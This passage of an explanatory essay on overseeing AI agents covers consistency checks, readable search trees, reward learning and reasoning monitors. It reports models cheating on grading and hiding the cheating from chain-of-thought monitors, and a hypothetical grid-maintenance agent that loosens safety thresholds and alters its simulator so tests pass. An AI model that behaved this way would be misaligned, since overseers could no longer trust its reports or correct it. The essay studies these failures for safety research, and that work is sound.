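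Unlike a forecast, a bail decision can't always be checked against what happens later. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed another crime if released. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with altered versions that were plainly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

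The bail rule rests on people's agreement that an additional crime is never a reason to release someone, whereas the rule for the rotated chessboard follows from a theorem. Almost everyone would accept the bail rule, so the 78 cases that violate it are good evidence of a fault. But a model that denied bail to everybody would pass the test.

### What five experts found in a search tree

A planning agent makes many intermediate predictions before reaching its final score, and an overseer can check those for contradictions too. Unlike AlphaZero, the agent that Lam and colleagues studied had to learn the effects of its actions, so its search tree could also contain mistakes about the world.

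They used the engine of the video game StarCraft 2 to build a game called Tug of War. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, each player chooses a lane and buys buildings there, which produce soldiers of three types that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. The soldiers march and fight without further orders. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins, and if nobody has done so after 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

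The agent plans with three learned parts. One ranks the possible purchases and keeps the promising ones. A world model predicts the map 30 seconds later, and a value model estimates the chance of winning from that predicted map. The search looks two rounds ahead. It combines 20 of the agent's purchases with 10 of the opponent's in the first round, and 5 with 3 in the second, so one tree can end in 3,000 predicted states (20 × 10 × 5 × 3). The agent picks the purchase that does best against the opponent's strongest replies.

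The screen first shows only the line of play that the agent rates highest, and users can open alternatives beside it. Each node is a small map showing the buildings, the number of soldiers in each part of each lane and the health of the four bases. The agent's probabilities for the different ways the game could end appear next to each purchase. People can read all this because the agent plans with the same quantities that the screen displays.

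Three developers of the software and two designers of the agent searched for flaws together for about four hours, over several sessions. They began with 13 games that the agent had lost. The early decisions taught them little, because the agent gave nearly every purchase the same chance of winning. They then concentrated on moments just before that chance suddenly dropped and on decisions where it varied sharply from one purchase to another. There they found several predictions that the game makes impossible:

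- At one decision the agent predicted that a base would be almost destroyed and then, 30 seconds later, healthier. Bases in this game never recover.
- It predicted that the opponent would have two soldiers of a type called immortals, although the opponent had no building that produces them.
- In two branches where both players bought only in the top lane, it predicted different numbers of soldiers in the bottom lane.
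- It predicted that one of its bases would have roughly no health left, which loses the game, but the search continued for another round and gave the agent some chance of winning.

AlphaZero avoids the last of these errors because its search stops at terminal positions. The team also found two nearly identical lines of play in which the agent expected to win in different lanes. This was a good reason to suspect the value estimate, although it breaks no rule, since a small difference can occasionally decide a game.

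A program can check for a flaw as simple as rising health. The team wrote a script that searched every state in every tree from six lost games. In four of them, the agent had predicted shortly before it lost that base health would rise, sometimes by more than 10 percent. The script didn't cover any games that the agent won, so the result shows that the error was common but not that it caused the defeats.

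*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) turned the script into a general method. It stored the agent's trees in a database that users can search for violations of any rule about a single predicted state, the step from one state to the next, or symmetry. A symmetry rule might require that swapping the two lanes also swaps the predictions.

The developers tried this on one lost game with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted steps. In 26,540 of those steps, about a quarter, the health of the enemy's top base rose. The agent still won 80 to 90 percent of its games against other agents, so its win rate did not show how often its world model was wrong. But the count is weak evidence of harm, because the study's example rule flags any rise above 5 points, when a full base has 2,000, and an error that raised the enemy's health equally in every branch might not change which purchase ranked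 best.

People without special knowledge of the agent can write such rules. Seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning, but had never seen the game, each had a half-hour lesson and about an hour and a half to work. They wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 of them always true in the game and 12 usually true. The remaining 16 rested on misunderstandings, so somebody has to check the rules as well as the agent.

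The students' most common kind of rule, with 26 examples, flagged impossible wins and losses, such as a positive chance of winning in a lane where the agent's base is already gone. These rules depend on the game's outcome function. An overseer of the household robot could write similar rules about cups and cupboards, but not about winning, because the robot has no such function.

### Consistent agents with the wrong objective

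All the impossible predictions in Tug of War are mistakes about how the game works, and anyone who knows the game can recognize them. An agent can have a wrong preference without making any such mistake. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how much of the kitchen counter is clear. It gives a score of 0.9 to sweeping everything into a bin bag and 0.6 to washing the dishes, which takes longer. Its world model correctly predicts that sweeping will put the owner's medicine in the rubbish. The scores stay the same if the kitchen is mirrored or the request is reworded, and they accurately predict the robot's future reward. An overseer could therefore run consistency checks on this robot indefinitely and find no violation.

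Chess allows an exact version of the argument. Suppose a programmer reverses the rewards, so that a player gets +1 for being checkmated and −1 for giving checkmate, and training then produces a perfect engine for this reward. Its values obey the same equation for perfect play as an ordinary engine's, and differ only because the terminal positions have different values. Its evaluation would still stay the same after rotating a board without pawns, playing a forced move, or playing the best move. The engine would therefore satisfy all four of the rules that Fluri and colleagues tested, even though it would be trying to lose every game.

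Those rules hold for both the original reward and the reversed one, so checking them cannot show which one the engine has learned. One finished game against an ordinary opponent would show it, because anyone can see who was checkmated, but the kitchen provides no such result.

An overseer can write rules that are less neutral. The bail test is one, and a similar rule for the robot might be that a plan should never score higher because it also destroys something the owner needs. The overseer could then expose the bin-bag robot by comparing the kitchen with and without the medicine on the counter. But each such rule is a piece of the objective that somebody has written down, so it can catch only wrong preferences that people have foreseen.

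The proof that a contradiction reveals an error assumes that a true answer exists, even if nobody knows it. That assumption may not hold for a household robot. Two people who share the kitchen may disagree about whether old newspapers are rubbish. If the robot keeps them on Monday and throws them out on Tuesday, it is inconsistent, but neither decision is obviously mistaken.

A readable tree can also expose wrong preferences more directly, without the owner finding a contradiction. The owner can look at the plan, see that the medicine ends up in the rubbish, and stop the robot before it acts. This works only if the world model keeps track of the medicine. The Tug of War agent's states leave out the health of individual soldiers because the agent could play well without it. A robot's states might likewise record only the number of objects on the counter. Every node would then be readable and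 correct, but the owner would approve the plan because the tree would show a clear counter and not where the medicine went.

### Planning without a readable tree

The database method works only if the parts of each state are labelled. For example, a search for rising base health requires a number in the tree labelled as base health. MuZero's latent states have no such labels, so Lam and colleagues exclude agents of its kind. In 2022, they knew of no method that could reliably translate latent states into quantities a person could write rules about.

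Some consistency checks still work on engines that plan with a learned model, such as MuZero, because the rules that Fluri and colleagues tested use only the engine's inputs and outputs. A tester can give MuZero two mirror-image versions of a Go board and compare the scores it returns. But the tester can no longer see whether a plan passes through an impossible situation. This matters because a search can settle on a plan that works only in a faulty model.

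Other agents plan without a separate search program. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent has no built-in world model or tree search. Its three-layer network runs three times before each move.

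The researchers nonetheless found plans inside the agent's network. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal numbers to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the arrows first followed a short route that would not work and then switched to a longer one. Changing the internal numbers that represented a plan also changed the agent's behaviour.

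An overseer learns far less from these arrows than from a search tree. The researchers had to guess in advance which concepts the agent might use for planning. Their task was easier because Sokoban is played on a grid and the network stores its information about each square in a matching place. The arrows also come from a second trained model, so they can be wrong in ways that AlphaZero's visit counts cannot.

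### Written reasoning as a partial substitute

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this text to the working a person jots down for a hard mathematics problem. A network can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so the model writes an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step. The text is therefore part of the model's computation, and a person can read it.

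A language model's written reasoning resembles a search tree in that it breaks a decision into steps that an overseer can check one at a time. But AlphaZero picks its move from its visit counts by a fixed rule, and no such rule connects a model's written reasoning to its answer. The model may also use considerations that never appear in the text. And while a database query can find every node in a search tree where health rises, finding every dubious step in pages of prose takes judgment, often that of another language model.

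One model can detect another's cheating by reading its reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper OpenAI published in March 2025, tested this on programming tasks where models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of solving the problem. GPT-4o detected cheating by a stronger model, o3-mini, far better when it read that model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

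If training penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less, or by cheating as much as before without writing about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence of such silent cheating, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small existing training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the written reasoning.

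Over that run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of its cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the features are a fair measure of how often it cheated, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

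In a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden, talk about cheating stayed about the same. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline, although two runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. AlphaZero's visit counts don't have this problem, because people wrote the code that records them and training doesn't alter it. A language model's reasoning comes from the same network that training adjusts, so pressure on the reasoning can change it without changing the model's behaviour.

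A model may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, identifies the reported technique as recurrent depth, which generally means running the same network layers several times before producing the next word. The Sokoban agent does something similar on a tiny scale, running its three layers three times per move.

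Hashim quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the news, if true, might be the worst development yet for AI safety. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said publicly that the company is committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the same chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. If more of the reasoning does move into the network, overseers can still check for contradictions by asking a model the same question in two wordings, or by asking it for the chances of an event and of its opposite, because these tests don't require reading the model's reasoning.

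## Where an open-world agent's values come from and why they are uncertain

Consistency checks cannot catch a household robot that consistently pursues the wrong aim. To judge its aim, an overseer has to ask where the robot's reward came from. A chess engine's reward comes from the result of the game. Outside games, developers have to build a substitute, usually from people's comparisons of the agent's behavior, hand-written proxies or written principles.

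People compare two results and pick the better one, and a network learns to predict their choices. That network then serves as the reward model.

A hand-written proxy is a quantity that a programmer can compute and expects to rise along with what people want, such as the share of the kitchen counter that is clear. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two well-known failures. The designers of a boat-racing agent wanted fast laps and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished a lap. In a 1998 experiment, an agent steering a bicycle earned rewards for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it without arriving.

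Developers can write principles for how the agent should behave, and a person or another model then scores how well its behaviour fits them. Developers often combine this method with others. Any combination produces a number that training or planning treats as the reward.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every result a score *r*, and the chance that a judge prefers result *A* to result *B* depends on the gap between their scores:

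$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

When two results have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A result that leads by 1 point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88 percent chance. Training infers the scores from the choices. If 73 of 100 judges prefer a kitchen with the dishes washed to one with the dishes stacked by the sink, the best-fitting scores put the first kitchen about 1 point ahead.

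A reward model's predicted choices depend only on the differences between its scores. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A score of zero therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a value of zero in chess, which means an even game. The constant can still affect behaviour if the agent decides when to stop. Comparisons between equally long video clips would fit both a reward of +1 for each minute of work and a reward of −1, but the first gives the agent a reason to dawdle and the second gives it a reason to hurry.

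*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the formula assumes about the people who compare:

- Their preferences don't run in circles.
- A single number captures everything they care about.
- The gap between two scores alone determines how often they choose each result.
- Each comparison is independent of the others, and it makes no difference who is judging.

Real judges often violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose 70 percent of judges prefer a fast tidy-up to a thorough one, 70 percent prefer a thorough one to a quiet one, and 70 percent prefer a quiet one to a fast one. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest approximation the formula allows, weighting each pair of results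 by how often judges compared it. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developers happened to show. If judges see all three pairs equally often, the three tidy-ups get the same score. If they see fast against thorough more often than the other pairs, the fast one scores highest and the thorough one lowest.

Differences between people cause a subtler problem. Suppose ten people share a kitchen. Six would like the robot to throw out old newspapers, with a score gap of 2.5, and four badly want to keep them, with a gap of 5. If each person makes one comparison, throwing them out wins about 56 percent of the time, but keeping them has the higher average score, by (4 × 5 − 6 × 2.5) / 10 = 0.5 points. Throwing them out would also win about 56 percent of the time if all ten people preferred it by 0.23 points. The comparisons look the same in both cases, but the option with the higher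 average score differs.

Asking more people once each does not help. Aiyer and Shao (2026) credit this result to earlier work by Gölz and colleagues and study what happens when each person repeats the same comparison in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* They prove that the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average score that the ranking has to resolve. But data with repeated comparisons are scarce. In an early dataset from LM Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each. The proof also treats repeated answers as independent, but a person who remembers an earlier answer may give it again.

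Judges also make mistakes that have nothing to do with their values. They work under time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that they may prefer an answer because it is longer or more confident, even when it is wrong. A reward model that predicts these judges' choices perfectly will reward length and confidence.

### Three uncertainties that chess keeps small

An overseer who doubts a robot's values may be uncertain about what people want, what the reward model learned, or what the robot came to pursue. An error can occur in one of these without occurring in the others, and each requires different evidence.

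The rules of a game settle what counts as winning, but people may disagree about what they want, change their minds, or never have considered a particular case. More data about a household robot cannot settle whether the household wants its newspapers kept.

The reward model is a network and may have learned something other than what its judges meant. If they worked from photographs of the counter, it may have learned to score clear counters highly regardless of where the medicine went. Because a reward model is a proxy fitted to comparisons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing its predictions on comparisons held back from training, its calibration, and the behaviour it produces. The held-back comparisons show whether it predicts the judges' choices, but they would not reveal the error if all the judges had missed the medicine. AlphaZero has no learned reward model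 that could be wrong in this way.

An agent can also come to pursue something other than its reward, even when the reward is exactly right. Suppose the robot earned a high reward in every training kitchen whenever the counter ended up clear. A robot that aims at clear counters and one that aims at what the owner wants would behave identically until they reached a kitchen where the two aims conflict. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's document on how its models should behave, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations.

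Much of what AlphaZero pursues is visible in its hand-written search. Its network might still overrate some feature of a position, such as extra pawns, but that would be an error in predicting results, and finished games can reveal it.

### Why an overseer cannot read the reward off the values

An agent's value estimates might seem to offer a shortcut, since they add up the rewards it expects. Many agents discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. Let *Q(s,a)* now stand for the total discounted reward that an agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. When the action has a single, certain result, the equation that ties values to rewards becomes

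$$r = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

where *s′* is the next situation. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot gives opening a cupboard a *Q* of 0.9. Perhaps opening it earns nothing but leads to a situation worth 1, because a cup can now go inside. Or perhaps opening it earns 0.9 and leads to a situation worth 0. The same *Q* fits a robot that opens cupboards to put cups away and a robot that is rewarded for opening cupboards.

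To separate the two cases, the overseer needs to know γ, where the action leads, and the value of that next situation. A robot with a readable world model might supply all three, and the overseer could then subtract γ*V(s′)* from *Q* to get the reward. But network estimates are approximate. With γ = 0.9, if *Q* is 0.05 too high and *V(s′)* is 0.05 too low, the result is a reward of 0.095 where there is none. A robot that works from *Q* estimates alone may not have a readable world model.

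*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation in the opposite direction, inferring an agent's beliefs about the world from known rewards. One goal is often not enough to determine those beliefs. In a maze with a single exit, a cell's value depends only on its distance from the exit, so the values can't show which of two equally distant cells an action leads to. Adding goals narrows the possibilities, because cells that are equally far from one exit are usually at different distances from another. In a small grid world of four rooms, the researchers recovered the world model almost exactly from one goal when actions had predictable results, from four when wind disturbed the agent, and from 20 when it could be teleported.

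This helps with reading an agent's beliefs, but the method takes the rewards as given, and the robot's overseer wants to find the rewards. The recovered world model may reveal little about them. When the researchers trained one agent to reach positions and another to reach speeds in the same simulated car task, they recovered nearly identical world models from both.

Watching what the agent does won't settle the matter either, because different rewards can make the same behaviour best. A deliberate use of this fact is reward shaping, in which a trainer adds rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster. Marklund and colleagues credit a safe way of doing it to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The trainer assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each situation and changes the reward for a step to

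$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the discounted terms are added up over all the steps, each positive Φ term cancels the negative one from the next step. If Φ is zero where the task ends, only the Φ of the starting situation remains. Every plan from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan stays the best. This means two robots with very different rewards could behave identically in every kitchen.

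### Means mistaken for ends

Shaping is harmless because the trainer takes back each bonus when the agent moves on. People who judge an agent's behaviour don't take back their approval in this way, and they may approve of a step only because of what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when she would rather have a healthier kind of ice cream.

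A small planning problem shows how much damage this confusion can do. Situation *S1* is one step before a goal. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, no other step earns a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of *S1* is therefore 1. The table compares three rewards: the original, a shaped reward whose potential Φ is 1 at *S1* and 0 elsewhere, and a reward that mistakenly treats the value of *S1* as something earned by being there.

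| | Original reward | Shaped reward | Value of S1 mistaken for a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter S1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Wait one step at S1 | 0 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Go from S1 to the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for entering S1, then finishing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Total for entering S1, then waiting forever | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under the mistaken reward, an agent that plans perfectly never reaches the goal, because waiting at *S1* earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is more than it earns by finishing. Even a much smaller mistake has this effect. If each step at *S1* earns a bonus *b*, waiting forever earns *b*/(1 − γ) and finishing earns *b* + γ, so waiting earns more whenever *b* > 1 − γ. This threshold is 0.1 here, and only 0.01 for a more far-sighted agent with γ = 0.99.

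Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that maximizes its undiscounted average reward per step. Their example has a common state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward *M*, after which the agent returns to the common state. The agent can stay at the stepping stone for any number of steps, but each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε.

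If *M* is 100 and ε is 0.01, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone +5 and is otherwise correct. Under that learned reward, going round the cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The theorem holds for any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value, however slight, as long as *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

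Ordinary reward learning can produce this mixing. Suppose judges compare short clips of a robot, and judge each by both what happens in it and how promising the situation is at the end. They prefer a clip that ends with the robot at the sink and the water running to one that ends with it in the hallway, though neither shows a clean dish. But the learning method assumes that only the rewards inside the clip affected their choice. The learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if the clips being compared are single steps from the same starting point, the comparisons link all the situations, and data are unlimited. With longer clips, the learned reward is a blend of reward and value.

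The proof of disaster covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely when high rewards are hard to revisit and unrewarding but promising situations are easy to revisit, but they leave the general theorem to future work. The result also depends on how people judge actions. If their choices reflect how good each action is compared with the best one available, the best action scores zero and all others score less, so lingering brings no reward. Research by Knox and colleagues, which the paper discusses, confirms that an exact reward of this kind preserves the best behaviour, but agents trained on approximations of it did poorly.

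A 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues also provides evidence from real training. Agents played Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it paced beneath a window where a suspect was hiding. The researchers could recognize these failures easily because each game keeps its own score.

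Chess offers the same protection. Capturing material is a means of winning, but a badly designed engine might treat it as the goal. It would take pawns while its king was under attack and pass up checkmates to capture more pieces. Its own scores would look excellent, but anyone who counted its losses and draws would see the error.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a case with no such count. An AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder, whose treatment involves resisting an urge, such as handwashing, for increasingly long periods. Its reward model learned from transcripts of good therapists and rewards short periods of resistance. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the system gets the most reward by repeating short exercises indefinitely. Each session would look like competent therapy, so someone would have to track the patients' recovery separately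 to notice that nobody was getting better.

### Whether a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

A therapist that never cures anyone is a bad product, but its makers could withdraw it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that we should expect much worse from very capable agents with a fixed consequentialist objective, which scores the outcomes an agent brings about and never changes. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, for example by how closely they imitate a person's.

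In their main example, an electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so the code still passes. Both measures look good while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent would be safer because the company would be unlikely to accept its changes.

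The general argument compares two ignorant agents. One knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes and does the equivalent of flailing about, so the grid keeps running as before. The other understands the world perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary reward. The argument assumes that the second agent does far worse, because it can remake the world and has no reason to make it one that people like. Catastrophe means falling below a threshold *V†* set between these two levels of performance. To stay above it, a capable agent needs a reward that carries at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

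$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p} \times D(V^\dagger \,\Vert\, \varepsilon)$$

Here ε is a number near zero that reflects how well an agent with an arbitrary reward does. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. It grows as ε shrinks, and is roughly the amount of information needed to point out one safe outcome. The number *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome. If *p* is one in a million, the designer needs about a million safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be impossible.

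For the coding agent, the researchers suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. No company could supply that much information. But *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and a full description of one can be far longer than *D*. With *V†* at 0.5 and ε at one in a million, *D* is only about 9 bits. Safe outcomes would have to be astronomically rarer than that for *D* to reach terabytes. At 9 bits each, a million outcomes would take 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 9 million comparisons, which would be expensive but conceivable. A billion outcomes would need 9 billion, too many for human judges, though a model also learns about human wishes from the text it is trained on.

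The theorem also assumes that knowing how desirable one outcome is doesn't help predict how desirable any other is. Learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would therefore teach an agent nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. The researchers recognize this problem and prove a version in which similar outcomes form groups with equal rewards. They argue that groups may be no easier to achieve than single outcomes, but this relies on the outcomes in a group being either all achievable or all impossible. A group as broad as "the lights stay on all year" would be achievable almost anywhere, which would shrink the bound to a few bits. But it would also give the same reward to a year in which the lights stayed on because the agent had disabled the safety shutdowns. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well learned rewards generalize to situations that only a very capable agent could create,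 and the theorem doesn't settle that.

Its agent also knows its environment fully and maximizes a fixed reward. Developers usually limit optimization by stopping training early or by penalizing a model for drifting far from its starting point. The researchers prove that such limited optimization can beat doing nothing, even when the reward carries very little information. They call this Goldilocks' law, but it doesn't specify how much optimization is right. Many systems also stop learning before release, and the researchers leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

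Designers can also correct a reward as they go, and an agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. An engineer at the electricity company who noticed the first loosened threshold could reject the change and rewrite the reward. The researchers agree that people can fix any given failure once they find it, but think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. Their argument therefore applies most strongly when a company gives a very capable agent a fixed reward and then leaves it alone.

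AlphaZero also maximizes a fixed objective that scores outcomes, and it does so with superhuman skill. It is safe because the rule for checkmate fully defines its objective and because the engine can only move pieces.

### Written descriptions of intended behaviour

A developer might reply that it has written down its objective too. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Like the rules of chess, the Model Spec is public. This reduces the uncertainty about what the designers want, because people can see whether OpenAI regards a behaviour as intended or as a fault.

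A computer cannot apply a value such as care the way it applies the rule for checkmate. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a particular answer did so. OpenAI wrote in March that the guidance for unclear cases offers considerations to weigh rather than a "single mechanical rule".

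The values also conflict, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. In a passage he quotes, the Spec rejects purely literal obedience because it fails in unforeseen cases. It also rejects a model that privately decides what people "really" want, because that takes the decision away from them. By this reasoning, the kitchen robot should point out the medicine before it clears the counter and let the owner choose. That is sensible, but it leaves open how many such warnings are worth an owner's time. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

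Unlike a game's outcome function, OpenAI's Model Spec changes over time. OpenAI says the document usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. According to Mowshowitz, the October revision let users override a rule about controlling side effects. When OpenAI compared older and newer models, it found that part of the newer models' apparent improvement came from judging the older ones by newer policies.

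A description of intended behaviour is also weak evidence of actual behaviour. Citing Reuters, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the October version. Guo and Wolfe (2026) had released a set of tests for the Spec that March, designed to cover as many of its statements as possible with few scenarios. Such tests can find violations, but unlike a count of checkmates, their results depend on a person or another model judging whether each answer complies.

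### How people check each other's aims

People routinely oversee each other without outcome functions. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and employers decide whether someone is acting in the firm's interest. OpenAI similarly compares the Spec to a written constitution, which cannot cover every case in advance and needs rulings to interpret it. On this view, overseers can work without an outcome function if they have particular cases, reasons that others can examine, and a way to correct bad decisions.

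An overseer can do much of the work of checking values that have no formula by using cases on which nearly all judges agree. Almost everyone would agree, for example, that the robot should not throw away the medicine, even if they disagree about newspapers.

Oversight of people also fails at times. Economists have found that when an employer can observe only part of someone's work, paying for what is measurable can draw effort away from what the employer wants. Still, people can guess at a colleague's motives from their own, and the colleague usually has a reputation to protect. They may lack this help when judging an AI agent. An agent trained on human approval has also practiced producing what judges approve of, so their approval is weaker evidence of its aims than it would be for a person without that training.

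AI agents are easier to check than people in one respect, because a developer can put copies of the same agent through thousands of staged situations and repeat any of them exactly. The results are informative only if the agent acts the same way when the situation is real. The October Spec instructs models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test. Developers will find it hard to test whether a model does this, because every staged situation is itself a test.

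## What deeper search does to errors in the value estimate

A wrong value does more damage the harder an agent searches for plans that score well on it. Suppose the household robot considers only a few plans, all of them ways of washing and stacking the dishes. Its reward model may overrate putting the dishes in a bin bag, but the robot never considers that plan. If it considers a thousand times as many plans, it will probably find that one and choose it. Chess engines, by contrast, usually play better the longer they search, because the search keeps reaching facts that override the network's estimate.

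### How search corrects a chess engine

Haque and colleagues followed one such correction in an endgame where, according to the tablebase, the pawn move d4 wins and the king move Kb3 only draws. Lc0's network wrongly valued Kb3 (0.1457) above d4 (0.1053), and its policy gave the two moves almost equal probabilities. The search chose Kb3 at every budget up to 1,600 passes. From about 1,500 passes, d4 had the higher selection score, so the search visited it more often. At about 2,200 passes, the average value for d4 jumped because the tree was deep enough to confirm the win. From 2,700 passes, the engine played d4.

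The network was the same throughout, so the correction came from the positions that the search added. The rules determine exactly which positions can follow d4, and a win is easier to recognize in positions closer to the end. When a line reaches checkmate or a draw, the engine uses the actual result instead of an estimate. One such result barely changes an average over hundreds of passes, but later passes along a winning line also return high scores. As the average for d4 rises, the selection formula sends more passes there.

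A wrong value takes much longer to correct than a wrong policy. In another endgame, Lc0's policy ranked a queen move that draws slightly above the queen move that wins, but its value estimate was far higher for the winning move (0.3477 against 0.0067), and the search found the win within a few passes. In a third endgame, the policy and the value estimate both favoured a king move that draws (valued at 0.9144, against 0.8501 for the best winning move), and the search needed about 12,000 passes to change its choice.

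Search can also correct a value estimate using facts other than the results of finished games. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained an AlphaZero agent to cross a small maze and then moved the gaps in the walls. The network's values still led towards the old gaps, but the agent planned with a correct map of the new maze. They argue that enough search would eventually correct any such error, but it can take a long time because walking into a wall carries no penalty. The estimate falls only as the delay makes the distant reward count for less. Their improved version searches fewer lines more deeply, keeps its search tree between moves, and cuts off any line that returns to a square it has already visited. They report nearly optimal navigation even with little search. All of this depends on a correct map and a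 goal that the maze defines.

### Errors that longer searches leave in place

Averaging many evaluations cancels errors only if some are too high and others too low. If a network misjudges every position that contains a certain pattern, its evaluations of all the positions that follow a move may share the error. More search then produces a steadier average that is still wrong, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

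Husna and Müller found that more search sometimes made KataGo's choices worse in Go endgames, which they checked with an exact solver. They doubled KataGo's search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. With the strong network, the success rate rose, then fell. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, but further search lowered that move's estimated value and KataGo switched to a losing one. It had given the losing moves high chances of winning all along, so its correct choice at 1,600 visits was partly luck. In another problem, it gave every move, including the only winning one, less than a 40 percent chance of winning, and it spent almost all its visits beyond 25,600 on a losing move. A tree with two moves per position contains about 131,000 positions after 16 moves, so most of these searches probably stopped well before the end of the game, when the score is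 counted.

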